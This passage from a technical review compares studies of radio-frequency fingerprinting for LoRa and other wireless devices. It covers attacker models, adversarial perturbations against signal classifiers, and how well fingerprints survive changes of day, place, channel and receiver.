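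Albousayri and Hamdaoui distinguish three levels of attacker access. With full access, the attacker has the victim's receiver and its classifier. With limited access, the attacker controls the receiver but not the classifier, and trains a surrogate classifier on recordings from the receiver. With no access, the attacker has neither and must record the devices with other equipment from another position.

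The two schemes can rank the same attacker differently. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's network, but the testbed's only receiver recorded training data for both the attacker and the victim. Under the newer scheme, that attacker has limited access.

An attacker with "no access" cannot access the victim's receiver or classifier but can still record the devices themselves. Albousayri and Hamdaoui made some of the attacker's recordings through a cable, which a real attacker could do only with physical access to the device. They also used the same model of software-defined radio for the attacker and the victim, so the test does not show how well the attack would work with a very different receiver.

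In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has a colluder. The colluder listens to both the target device and the attacker from another location and reports how much their fingerprints differ. The attacker does not need to know the channel or the exact effect of the transmitting hardware, but the colluder needs the victim's classifier and feature extraction method. Xu and colleagues suggest that a surrogate could replace the classifier.

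Their simulation omits the receiver's distortion, on the grounds that it is the same for every signal that a given receiver records. But the colluder and the victim have different receivers, so the simulation leaves out one of the differences that the no-access category is meant to capture. It does include the distortions that the attacker's own transmitter adds, which earlier work often ignored. Xu and colleagues compared seven earlier attacks and found that only one accounted for these distortions, while six assumed that the attacker knew the network's structure.

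### Direct injection and over-the-air delivery

In direct injection, researchers feed the altered data to the classifier in software. In an over-the-air test, a radio transmits the attacker's signal. If attacker A sends a perturbation v while device B transmits a packet x, the receiver records

y = R( h_B * F_B(x) + h_A * F_A(v) ) + n

Direct injection leaves out most of this equation and adds v to recorded data, so the attacker's hardware, F_A, and channel, h_A, cannot distort the perturbation. A radio signal also has to remain decodable. Restuccia and colleagues point out that too strong a perturbation makes the attack fail, because a receiver discards packets it cannot decode. Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticise earlier studies for reporting success rates without checking how many bits the receiver would get wrong.

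Ma and colleagues add the perturbation especially late, to the channel-independent spectrogram that the network takes as input. They chose this to represent the worst case for the defender. The spectrogram is computed by dividing neighbouring columns, so the spectrogram of two combined radio signals is not the sum of their separate spectrograms. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the network is to a small change in its input, but does not show whether any transmitter could produce that change.

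What an attacker knows and how the signal is delivered are separate assumptions. A no-access attacker can prepare a signal without touching the victim's equipment, but experimenters who inject that signal directly have supplied the access themselves. Albousayri and Hamdaoui therefore test both forms of delivery. Simulations fall in between, since they can include a channel and the attacker's hardware, but only as accurately as the researchers model them.

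### The main studies compared

| Study | Protocol | Enrolled devices | Attacker's knowledge | Delivery | Could the classifier reject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues | Wi-Fi; ADS-B (aircraft position broadcasts) | 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft; 5 radios on a testbed | Whole network, or only its output | Simulated channel; radio testbed | No such option described |
| Karunaratne and colleagues | None specified | 10 simulated; 6 radios on a testbed | Modulation, and whether each signal was accepted | Simulated channel; radio testbed | Yes |
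| Sagduyu and Erpek | LoRa | 2, plus 2 synthetic rogues | Whole network, for one or both tasks | Direct injection | Yes, with a classifier trained on the rogues |
| Ma and colleagues | LoRa | Two groups of 10 | Four settings, white-box to black-box | Direct injection | No such option described |
| Xu and colleagues | IEEE 802.15.4 (short-range, low-power radio) | 10 simulated | Classifier and feature extraction, through a colluder | Simulated channel | No such option described |
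| *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* | Wi-Fi | 4 | Signal format and intercepted signals | Over the air | Not at first; later by a confidence threshold |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | Bluetooth Low Energy | Up to 31 | Full, limited or no access | Direct injection; cable; over the air | No |

Neither of the two LoRa studies transmitted its perturbations by radio. Sagduyu and Erpek included a classifier that could reject signals, but trained it on the same kind of synthetic rogue signals it later had to detect. Only Karunaratne and colleagues and the four-device Wi-Fi study used real radios to test an outsider against a classifier that could reject signals. All the enrolled devices in those two experiments were software-defined radios, not commercial sensors.

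All seven studies also treat the fingerprint as the only check. A LoRaWAN network that keeps its integrity codes would refuse an outsider without the key, whatever the fingerprint looked like. The refusal would not show whether the fingerprint had passed, so an attacker who relies on the receiver's decisions, like the one in the study by Karunaratne and colleagues, would learn nothing useful from it. An attacker with a stolen key would need a targeted attack, because the fingerprint has to match the device the key belongs to.

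## What theory says about forging a fingerprint

An attacker with a stolen LoRaWAN key still has to get the gateway to accept their radio as the genuine one. Theoretical work on radio fingerprints stresses how much can go wrong between the signal the attacker designs and the one the gateway measures. Theoretical work on neural networks, however, suggests that a classifier may accept inputs that look little like the genuine ones, which would give the attacker a wider range of signals that work.

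### Four properties of a trustworthy fingerprint

The theoretical framework of Zhang and colleagues builds on the distinction between the intrinsic fingerprint, at the transmitter, and the observed one, at the receiver. It treats the transmitter as a chain of K components, each of which distorts the output of the one before:

x_K = F_K( … F_2( F_1(x_0) ) … )

Here x_0 is the ideal signal and x_K is the signal that leaves the antenna. A later component can exaggerate or hide an earlier distortion, as when a filter suppresses part of what the mixer added. The intrinsic fingerprint is whatever in x_K depends on the device, as opposed to the message, the power or other settings. Nobody can observe it directly. The receiver obtains only

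ẑ = Φ( R( H(x_K) + n ) )

where H is the effect of the channel, n is noise, R is the receiver's hardware, and Φ is the software that turns the recording into a fingerprint. The result, ẑ, is the observed fingerprint.

Uniqueness, the first property in the framework, means that no two devices should have the same intrinsic fingerprint. Random variation in manufacturing does not guarantee this, because some differences may be too small to measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the space of possible fingerprints into cells and calculating how often two devices fall into the same cell, which they call a collision.

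Suppose there were a million cells and a device was equally likely to fall into any of them. K devices form K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding. Among 60 devices, the number that Shen and colleagues used, the chance of any collision would be about 0.2%. Among 10,000 devices, about 50 pairs would collide. Perfect separation in a laboratory test could therefore be little evidence that the same method would separate all the meters in a city.

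Stability and distinguishability are properties of the observed fingerprint. A fingerprint is stable if observations of the same device stay similar when the time, place or receiver changes. It is distinguishable if observations of different devices remain distinct. Each device's observations must vary less than their distance from those of any other device. Two radios with different intrinsic fingerprints may produce overlapping observations once the channel has distorted their signals.

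Improving one property can harm another. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that equalisation, which estimates the channel's effect and reverses it, also removes some of the hardware's features. The clouds then drift less but may lie closer together. Combining several packets can separate the clouds better but slows the decision. Collecting ten packets from a sensor that transmits once an hour would take at least nine hours.

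The last property, unforgeability, means that an attacker cannot reliably produce signals that the receiver accepts as coming from a legitimate device. Like stability, it concerns the observed fingerprint, so "copying a fingerprint" does not quite describe the attacker's task.

### Landing in the acceptance region

The acceptance region for a device is the set of observed fingerprints that the system accepts as belonging to it:

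A = { ẑ : the system accepts ẑ as this device }

A forger's waveform, radio and channel only have to produce, together, an observation inside A, so the forger does not need an oscillator or amplifier like the victim's.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why forging a fingerprint is still hard. Unlike an address, a waveform can only be copied approximately. The attacker may have to record the genuine device, estimate the features that matter and construct a suitable waveform. The attacker's own imperfect radio then distorts this waveform, and the channel distorts it again before the victim's receiver processes it. Every step can introduce an error, and one component may amplify or transform the error from another.

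They also argue that a forger must achieve "stable hitting", which means landing in the region repeatedly and controllably across packets, times, channels and receiver states. If each forged packet had an independent 80% chance of passing and the gateway required ten passes in a row, the forger would succeed only 11% of the time. But a genuine device that passed 97% of the time would fail the same test in about one case in four, so the gateway would have to tolerate some failures.

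The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because many of the errors in the attacker's hardware stay the same from packet to packet. A forger who passes once may well pass again. Stable hitting is also a demanding definition of success, since an attacker who wants to raise a false alarm from a smoke detector might need only one accepted packet.

Zhang and colleagues say that checks on freshness and timing, or a challenge that the device must answer, would make it harder for an attacker to succeed repeatedly. LoRaWAN's frame counter already lets the receiver detect old packets, but it would not stop an attacker who can use a stolen key to compute a valid code for a new packet.

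The framework does not show that fingerprints are unforgeable. That would require calculating the probability that a given attacker's signal lands in A, and Zhang and colleagues describe what the calculation should include but do not carry it out. They call existing studies "largely empirical" and consider the lack of a fundamental theory a key barrier to practical use. By contrast, the chance of correctly guessing LoRaWAN's integrity code follows from the code's length. The accumulation of errors is a reason to expect forgery to be difficult, but a better radio or feedback from the receiver could reduce those errors.

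### How wide the region should be

The acceptance region is under the defender's control. In the simplest case the system computes a score f(ẑ) and accepts the signal if the score reaches a threshold λ. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, in its part on authentication by channel, gives the best possible score for this purpose:

f(ẑ) = p(ẑ | genuine) / p(ẑ | forged)

The likelihood ratio test divides the probability of the observation ẑ if the genuine device sent it by its probability if a forger did. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test misses fewer forgeries at the same rate of false rejection. The defender rarely knows the denominator, though, because it depends on who attacks and how. A common substitute uses only the numerator, p(ẑ | genuine), which measures how typical the signal is of the device. According to the survey, this usually performs worse but requires no assumptions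 about the attacker.

The threshold has to balance accepting the real device against rejecting a forger. Suppose a fingerprint is a single number, and a device's packets scatter around its stored value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The device later warms up, and its average moves by 2 units. A forger's packets scatter equally widely around a point 4 units from the stored value.

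| Largest distance accepted | Genuine packets refused before the drift | Genuine packets refused after the drift | Forged packets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 4.6% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 units | 0.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 units | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

Widening the region from 2 units to 4 lets the gateway accept most of the drifted device's packets, but also half of the forged ones. If the forger came within 2 units, the forged packets would lie at the same distances as the drifted device's, and no distance threshold could separate them. The gateway could keep the region narrower by updating the stored value as the device drifts, as Cherniavskyi's prototype does.

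A real fingerprint consists of many numbers, and a classifier may draw the boundary of the region it accepts far from the genuine signals. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) demonstrated this in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, using systems that recognise people by face, voice, gait or touchscreen swipes. They explain it with a single feature between 0 and 1. If the genuine user's values all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, a boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on real people but accepts half of all random numbers in that range.

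They then sent random numbers to 16 combinations of biometric and classifier. In nine combinations, the average acceptance rate was higher than the system's equal error rate. One system that wrongly accepted other people 3% of the time accepted random inputs 78% of the time. Adding artificial noise to the training data as examples to reject brought the acceptance rate for random inputs below the ordinary false acceptance rate in 15 of the 16 combinations.

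For radio, this means a false acceptance rate measured with ordinary unenrolled devices may underestimate the risk from unusual signals. However, the biometric attack had the advantage of feeding numbers straight into the classifier. When the random inputs had to pass through feature extraction first, the attack succeeded 12% of the time in one system, compared with an equal error rate of 5%.

A system that compares each fingerprint with stored examples, like the 60-device LoRa system, can narrow the range of fingerprints it accepts as a match. But a neural network computes those fingerprints, and very different signals might produce similar ones.

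### Why small directed changes can mislead a classifier

Besides building a signal from nothing, an attacker can add a perturbation to a genuine one and try to push it across a boundary. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what has become the textbook explanation of why a very small perturbation may be enough. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If each input changes by δ_i, the score changes by

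w_1·δ_1 + w_2·δ_2 + … + w_n·δ_n

Suppose an abstract classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If every input moves up or down by 0.01, each move raises or lowers the score by 0.0001.

- **Aligned changes:** every change has the same sign as its weight, so all the shifts point the same way. The score moves by 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.
- **Random changes:** the signs are random, so most of the shifts cancel. The score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.003.

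The two perturbations have the same power. If the original score was 0.05 below the threshold, the aligned changes would push it over, while the random ones would need to add up to about 16 times their typical total. Alignment increases the effect by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 1,000 for a million.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after the researchers shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that did the most damage. A neural network trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86 to 90% of deliberately altered digits, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

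Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root relationship also holds for non-linear classifiers if their boundaries do not curve too sharply. With d inputs, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest directed change that alters the label. For an attacker who can move the input only within m randomly chosen directions, the factor is about √(d/m). In the example with 1,000 inputs, control over ten such directions would reduce the factor from 32 to roughly 10, so limited control weakens an attack but does not necessarily prevent it.

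This is why a test with random noise can give false reassurance. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) likewise argues that randomly sampled disturbances may fail to reveal that an input lies very close to a boundary. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues and Sagduyu and Erpek both found that ordinary noise had little effect on LoRa classifiers at powers where directed perturbations worked.

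Strong enough noise ruins a LoRa fingerprint, as the equal error rates given earlier show. The strongest noise in those tests had a tenth of the signal's power, whereas Ma and colleagues compared untargeted attacks using perturbations with at most a thousandth of the power of the classifier's input.

The linear explanation is incomplete, however. It assumes that a neural network behaves almost linearly close to any input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found substantial non-linearity even within a small distance, and more of it along the directed perturbations than along random ones.

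Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the region of inputs that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For small images of 3,072 numbers each, this region varied substantially in about 3,060 dimensions, whereas real images of the class varied in about ten by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted perturbations better. This supports the explanation but does not establish the cause. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the field has reached no consensus.

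If networks trained on radio signals behave like the networks in the image studies, a device's acceptance region may contain many signals that the device would never transmit. The image studies cannot show whether radio networks behave this way.

A thief with a stolen key needs the classifier to output one particular label, so it also matters how much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same images at different resolutions. Misleading perturbations became easier to find as the number of pixels rose. Targeted attacks required only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, needed much stronger perturbations for targeted attacks on their LoRa classifier.

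Some mathematicians have argued that such perturbations are unavoidable with enough inputs. Their proofs usually assume that the examples of each class spread out widely, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy very small regions. A robust classifier may therefore be possible in principle. The researchers leave open whether the weakness comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

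### What changes when the perturbation is a radio signal

The linear argument assumes that the attacker can set every δ_i exactly. A radio attacker controls only the waveform that enters the transmitter, and several things alter that waveform before it reaches the classifier.

The channel changes the perturbation's strength and phase, so a perturbation that was aligned with the weights when sent may arrive out of alignment. In the example with 1,000 inputs, reversing a random half of the signs would make the aligned perturbation no better than noise. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that identify a signal's modulation type. Attacks that ignored the channel failed, while a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel misled that receiver but no others. The channel therefore protects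 a gateway mainly against attackers who know little about the channel.

Poor timing has a similar effect. If the perturbation arrives slightly early or late, each change lines up with a weight intended for a different one. An attacker who waits to detect a packet also leaves its beginning unaltered. Ma and colleagues found that poor alignment made their perturbations less effective, although they simulated the delays in software.

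According to Albousayri and Hamdaoui, early studies of replay found that the attacker's radio adds further impairments of its own to the signal, which limits how well the replay passes for the original. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' assumption that fingerprints withstand replay. But a replayed signal can differ from the original and still fall inside the acceptance region, especially if the defender has widened it to allow for drift.

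Finally, the receiver preprocesses the signal, which may weaken some perturbations and strengthen others. Scaling every packet to a standard power removes any change that only makes the signal stronger, and correcting the carrier frequency offset removes a change that only shifts its frequency. The channel-independent spectrogram is harder to analyse because its division cancels some changes along with the channel, but when the divisor is close to zero, a small change to it can have a large effect on the result.

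## Measurements with no attacker present

The acceptance region has to be wide enough for the normal variation in a device's own fingerprint. Researchers measure this variation by training a network under one set of conditions and testing it on another day, in another place or with another receiver. They call such a change a domain shift. Networks did poorly in the early tests on LoRa devices. Newer methods perform far better under some shifts, but most of the evidence comes from small groups of devices close to the receiver.

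### Public recordings of LoRa devices

Collecting and labelling signals from dozens of devices takes so much work that many studies share the same recordings. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list six public LoRa data sets.

| Devices | Receivers | What changes between recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One | Spreading factor |
| 10 | 20, from cheap to high-end | Receiver, position, noise level |
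| 25 | Two of the same model | Day, place, distance, LoRa settings, receiver |
| 60 | One | Position, movement |
| 60 | Six models | Receiver, channel |
| 100 | One model | Day, indoor or outdoor site |

Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2022), in *Comprehensive RF Dataset Collection and Release*, describe the 25-device set, which consists of identical Pycom boards. They recorded the boards on five consecutive days indoors, outdoors and through a cable, and also outdoors at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. A cable removes the changing wireless channel, so the wired recordings can show how much the hardware itself drifts.

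The measurement distances are short for LoRa, which is meant to cover kilometres. The ten-device set with 20 receivers reaches 30 metres, and its signal-to-noise ratios range from 10 to 50 dB, whereas LoRa can work below 0 dB.

### Early tests under changed conditions

Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub (2022), in *Deep-Learning-Based Device Fingerprinting for Increased LoRa-IoT Security*, trained a convolutional network on the 25 devices and then changed one condition at a time. The devices were always 5 metres from the receiver, so the experiment did not test distance. Random guessing would have been 4% accurate.

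When conditions stayed the same, the network identified about 72% of signals using raw I/Q samples and about 82% using their Fourier transform. On another day or in another place, accuracy fell to about 46% with I/Q samples and about 6% with the Fourier transform. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers switched to a second receiver of the same model, though the drop was smaller with I/Q samples.

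Changing the spreading factor lowered scores the most. A network trained at a spreading factor of 7 and tested at 8, 11 or 12 scored about 4% with either kind of input, even on the same day, in the same room and with the same receiver. Ahmed and colleagues explain that LoRaWAN can adjust a device's spreading factor during normal operation to save energy and airtime. A gateway whose network was trained at only one setting might therefore stop recognising a device after a routine adjustment.

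The Fourier transform gave the best results under unchanged conditions and the worst on a new day, so an engineer who compared the two inputs only under unchanged conditions would have picked the wrong one. Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub also recorded a 1 MHz band around LoRa's 125 kHz channel to capture distortion that spills into neighbouring frequencies. With the Fourier transform, the wider band raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80% under unchanged conditions, but it did not prevent the drop on a new day, since the networks that fell to 6% already used it.

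*Uncovering the Portability Limitation of Deep Learning-Based Wireless Device Fingerprints* (2022) reports the same weaknesses to changes in day, receiver and LoRa settings on a testbed of 60 Pycom devices and two receivers.

### How a network learns the wrong thing

Training rewards a network for using any feature that separates the labels, even one that comes from echoes in the room rather than from the device. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. He and colleagues describe what such a network learns as a "coupled" fingerprint. It belongs to the transmitter, channel and receiver together, so it stops working when any one of them changes.

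The way researchers divide their recordings can hide the problem. For the tests of place, settings and receiver, Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub recorded each device once for 20 seconds under each condition. They cut the recordings into windows of about 8 milliseconds and used 80% of the data for training and 10% for testing. When a network is trained and tested under the same condition, each device's training and test windows therefore come from the same 20 seconds. The echoes and the oscillator's temperature hardly change in that time, so the network can score well by recognising the recording rather than the device.

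Testing on separate recordings exposes the shortcut, but each kind of shortcut needs its own test. Testing in a new place shows whether the network learned the room, testing with a new receiver shows whether it learned the receiver, and testing with a new message or spreading factor shows whether it learned the frame. Testing on another day is not enough if the devices stay where they were, because the walls around them are also the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record training and test data on different days and in environments with different channel conditions, including some with moving devices and some without a line of sight.

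Even a careful design can fail to account for antenna orientation. In the 60-device study, Shen and colleagues enrolled devices with vertical antennas and tested them at the same location with the antennas horizontal. Accuracy was 85.5%, and the system attributed nearly all of one device's packets to another. At a second location, the same change reduced accuracy to 71.1%. When the antennas were horizontal during both enrolment and testing, accuracy was at least 93.4% even though the location changed. A sensor that somebody knocks over might therefore become unrecognisable, and collecting more packets from it would not help.

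### Drift inside the device

The device's own hardware also changes. The best-documented example is the carrier frequency offset, which drifts as a device warms up, but Zhang and colleagues report that its average stayed fairly stable throughout a seven-month study of LoRa devices by Shen's group.

*Attack-Aware Synchronization-Free Data Timestamping in LoRaWAN* (2021) reports 87 hours of measurements from one LoRa device in a semi-outdoor corridor. The device's frequency offset tended to fall as the temperature rose, with a correlation of −0.78. The gateway treats a jump of more than 500 Hz as a sign of an attack. Ordinary variation would have triggered this alarm in 0.4% of cases if the device transmitted every 10 minutes, 1.3% if every 20 minutes and 1.7% if every 30 minutes.

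The longer a sensor goes without transmitting, the more its temperature can change before the next packet. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, a device that transmits every half hour would cause a false alarm about every 30 hours. Newer LoRa chips with temperature-compensated oscillators should cause fewer.

A device's carrier frequency offset can also change between seasons. *Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset* (2024) compares recordings of Wi-Fi devices made in winter and summer, five months apart. Some devices' offsets moved considerably while others barely changed, but the values remained roughly distinguishable. The Wi-Fi devices also drifted much more than the LoRa devices in an earlier study, so a tolerance chosen for one kind of device may not suit another.

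### Recognition through a changed channel

The channel-independent spectrogram, which divides each column by its neighbour to cancel the channel's effect, was an early attempt to fix these failures on LoRa. Shen and colleagues trained their network on 30 devices in a residential room, half a metre from the receiver. They augmented the training data with copies of the signals altered in software to imitate echoes and movement, then tested the system at several positions in an office building.

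With an ordinary spectrogram and no augmentation, the system worked well only at a nearby position with a clear line of sight. When someone carried the devices around, its accuracy was 55.9% in one room and 49.4% in another. The full system scored about 30 percentage points higher in these tests. Augmentation helped most where the signal was weak. Without it, the channel-independent spectrogram reached only 78.8% accuracy at the farthest position, probably because the division used to compute it is sensitive to noise.

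The system also recognised devices it had not been trained on. It identified 98.4% of packets from ten new devices of the same model, but only 88.67% from 15 devices of other models. Accuracy on the other models fell to 75.8% when the system was trained on ten devices instead of 30. An operator with mixed equipment would therefore need a neural network trained on a wide range of hardware.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, went back to the ordinary spectrogram. On a logarithmic scale, the effects that multiply in a spectrogram add up instead:

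log|Y| ≈ log|R| + log|H| + log|F(X)|

Here R is the receiver's effect, H the channel's and F(X) the signal as the device distorted it. The formula ignores noise and treats the receiver as a simple filter. During training, the network processes two packets from the same device, each recorded by a different receiver and altered by a different simulated channel. Only F(X) is the same in both packets, and the training rewards the network for giving them similar fingerprints.

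To test the method against channel changes alone, Ma and colleagues used a single receiver and ten of Shen's devices. Accuracy was above 93% at every fixed position and 91.2% in the hardest case, in which a person carried the devices without a line of sight to the receiver. The method beat the channel-independent spectrogram in every test. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the division used to compute the spectrogram removes useful hardware features along with the channel.

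Results from 2026 are much less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues tested their adapted language model on six data sets and compared it with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network that they modified to accept I/Q samples.

| Recordings, and what changed | Devices | ResNet-18, familiar conditions | ResNet-18, new conditions | Zhao and colleagues' method, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
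| LoRa, day | 25 | 89% | 10% | 24% |
| LoRa, line of sight lost | 10 | 58% | 2% | 20% |
| Bluetooth, position | 9 | 82% | 70% | 79% |
| Wi-Fi, day | 58 | 99% | 79% | 88% |
| Wi-Fi, day | 130 | 96% | 66% | 76% |
| Wi-Fi, distance | 16 | 76% | 7% | 18% |

On the ten LoRa devices, ResNet-18 did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 10%. A network with no usable information would also have scored about 10%, so this one had probably learned a feature that pointed to the wrong devices once the line of sight was gone.

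The new method more than doubled ResNet-18's accuracy on the 25 LoRa devices but still misidentified about three in four packets. When Zhao and colleagues supplied five labelled examples per device from the new days, accuracy rose to 41%. Labelling those examples requires another way to confirm which device sent each packet, which is the task the system is meant to perform.

Differences in input and training may explain much of the gap between these results and the 91.2% in the study by Ma and colleagues. Zhao's group reduced every signal to 256 I/Q samples, whereas eight preamble chirps at common settings provide 8,192. Ma's group also exposed its network to simulated channels during training. The comparison is inexact because the two groups tested different devices and different changes, but a good result for one LoRa system is still weak evidence that another will work.

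### Recognition through a different receiver

A LoRa device broadcasts to every gateway in range, so a network with several gateways must either enrol each device at every gateway or use a fingerprint that still works when the receiver changes. Replacing a failed gateway also changes the receiver. *WiSig* (2021) provides recordings of 174 Wi-Fi transmitters, made with 41 receivers on four days over a month, for research on fingerprints that do not depend on the receiver.

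Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, used WiSig recordings of six transmitters. Their network separates transmitter features from receiver features. A second classifier predicts from the transmitter features which receiver made the recording, and the training penalises the network when the prediction is correct.

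On receivers not used in training, the method identified 68.66% of signals after training with two receivers and 80.82% after training with five. Ordinary training improved from 59.54% to 77.20% with the same receivers, so most of the gain came from adding receivers rather than from the new method. The choice of receivers also mattered, since one group of four gave lower accuracy (71.28%) than one group of three (75.49%). With five training receivers, accuracy on three later days was between 76% and 82%. All the recordings came from one indoor testbed, where the channel was fairly stable.

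Ma and colleagues changed both the receiver and the channel between training and testing on LoRa devices. They trained a network on signals that two receivers recorded from ten stationary devices. They then tested it with six receivers, five of them new to the network, while a person carried each device around at 2 metres per second. Accuracy exceeded 85% on every receiver, with or without a line of sight. The cheapest receivers usually gave the lowest accuracy, which matters to an operator equipping many gateways.

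These results required 800 training packets from each device at each training receiver. A sensor that transmits once an hour would take more than a month to send that many, unless the operator made it transmit more often during enrolment. Ma and colleagues reduced the number of packets needed from each device by first training the network on unlabelled packets from other LoRa devices. In one single-receiver test with 20 labelled packets per device, this raised accuracy from 25.9% to 77.2%. With 200 packets per device, it made almost no difference.

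He and colleagues propose a way to add a receiver without collecting new data from every device. The old and new receivers both record a single transmitter, and a small network learns to convert the new receiver's signals into what the old one would have recorded. The original classifier can then stay unchanged. The method achieved more than 90% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB, with the channel also changing, but only in simulation.

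### What closed-set accuracy leaves out

All the accuracies above come from closed-set tests, in which the system only has to choose the right device from a list. In 2022 Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub noted that most research had this limitation, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues still described the closed-set task as probably the most studied.

Closed-set accuracy can indicate how often a gateway would refuse genuine devices. If the gateway rejected every packet whose label did not match its address, an accuracy of 91.2% would mean a false rejection rate of 8.8%, and a sensor reporting every hour would lose about two readings a day. Closed-set accuracy cannot be used to estimate false acceptance, because the test included no unenrolled devices. It is also an average, so it can hide a device that the system almost never recognises, like the one in the antenna test.

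A threshold for rejecting unknown devices would probably also reject some correctly labelled packets, so closed-set accuracy overstates how well the system would perform even on genuine devices.

### Tests with unenrolled devices

Shen and colleagues enrolled ten LoRa devices and tested their system against five rogue devices of the same model, which made the task harder because similar hardware produces similar fingerprints. The area under the curve was 0.9905 when they trained the network on 30 devices and 0.9479 when they trained it on ten. They did not report false acceptance and false rejection at a chosen threshold.

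The system could reach an area of 0.9905 by separating four of the rogues perfectly and scoring only about 0.95 on the fifth. Shen and colleagues ran this test in the residential room where the devices had enrolled. They tested a change of building separately, so their results do not show how many rogues the system would admit after a move.

Some Wi-Fi studies do give both error rates. Kong and Chen (2024), in *CSI-RFF*, extract fingerprints from channel state information, the receiver's estimate of how each frequency changed on the way. This estimate includes small ripples caused by the hardware. With 15 ordinary Wi-Fi cards mounted on a robot, their system had a false acceptance rate of about 1% and no observed false rejections, whether the robot was moving or not. The fingerprints stayed stable in data collected over about 14 months.

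They cite two earlier Wi-Fi systems with somewhat higher error rates. One, tested on eight access points, detected 97.24% of rogues with 1.47% false alarms. The other, tested on twelve, detected 96.55% with 4.31% false alarms.

Kong and Chen's conditions were much more favourable than those of a typical LoRa network. Their method requires a clear line of sight, the signal was on average about 2,500 times as strong as the noise (34 dB), and each fingerprint combined 20 measurements. If each measurement took one packet, a sensor that transmits once an hour would need most of a day to produce one fingerprint. The open-set LoRa system described earlier made considerably more errors even at 30 dB.

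## Tests that alter recorded signals in software

The measurements described so far were made without anyone trying to deceive the system. Both LoRa studies of perturbations tested deception by direct injection, which means adding the perturbation to a recorded signal in software. Researchers can then compare how the network labels the same packet with and without the perturbation, and can do so thousands of times, but they learn more about neural networks this way than about what an attacker could achieve in the field.

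### Earlier tests on wired and simulated signals

In 2020, Restuccia and colleagues ran the largest early test, using recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft made outside the laboratory. They calculated a weak jamming signal that would overlap with a genuine transmission, while limiting the number of bits that the receiver could get wrong. They also simulated the channel between the attacker and the receiver. When this channel weakened the jamming signal only slightly, accuracy fell from 70% to 20% for some of the ten Wi-Fi devices that the network recognised best.

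Before any attack, the network's overall accuracy was only 40% on the Wi-Fi devices and 60% on the aircraft, though guessing among 500 devices would be just 0.2% accurate. The LoRa studies count every misidentified signal as a success for the attacker, so by their measure an attacker who left the Wi-Fi signals unchanged would have scored 60%.

In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification*, Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021) generated signals in software, passed them through eight power amplifiers of the same model and sent the output to one receiver by cable instead of over the air. The data set was small, with 200 samples per amplifier. The attacker had full knowledge of the neural network, and untargeted perturbations reduced the network's accuracy towards 12.5%, the rate expected from random guessing among eight amplifiers.

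Targeted attacks needed much larger changes. In one example, the network began to mislabel an amplifier's signals at a very low perturbation level, but gave them the chosen label only at nine times that level, or about 81 times the power if the perturbation used its full allowance both times. Results also varied greatly between amplifiers. Doubling the permitted change raised the success rate against one of them from 20% to 67.5% but had little effect on another, so an average success rate can hide devices that are very easy or very hard to attack.

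In *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based RF Fingerprint Identification* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed perturbations to survive a fading channel, in which echoes make the signal's strength vary. Ma and colleagues object that the results came from simulation and that the victim's network was only 61% accurate before the attack. Albousayri and Hamdaoui add that the attacker has to know the exact sequence the classifier examines. This objection is weaker for LoRa systems that use only the standard preamble.

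### Perturbing one LoRa packet at a time

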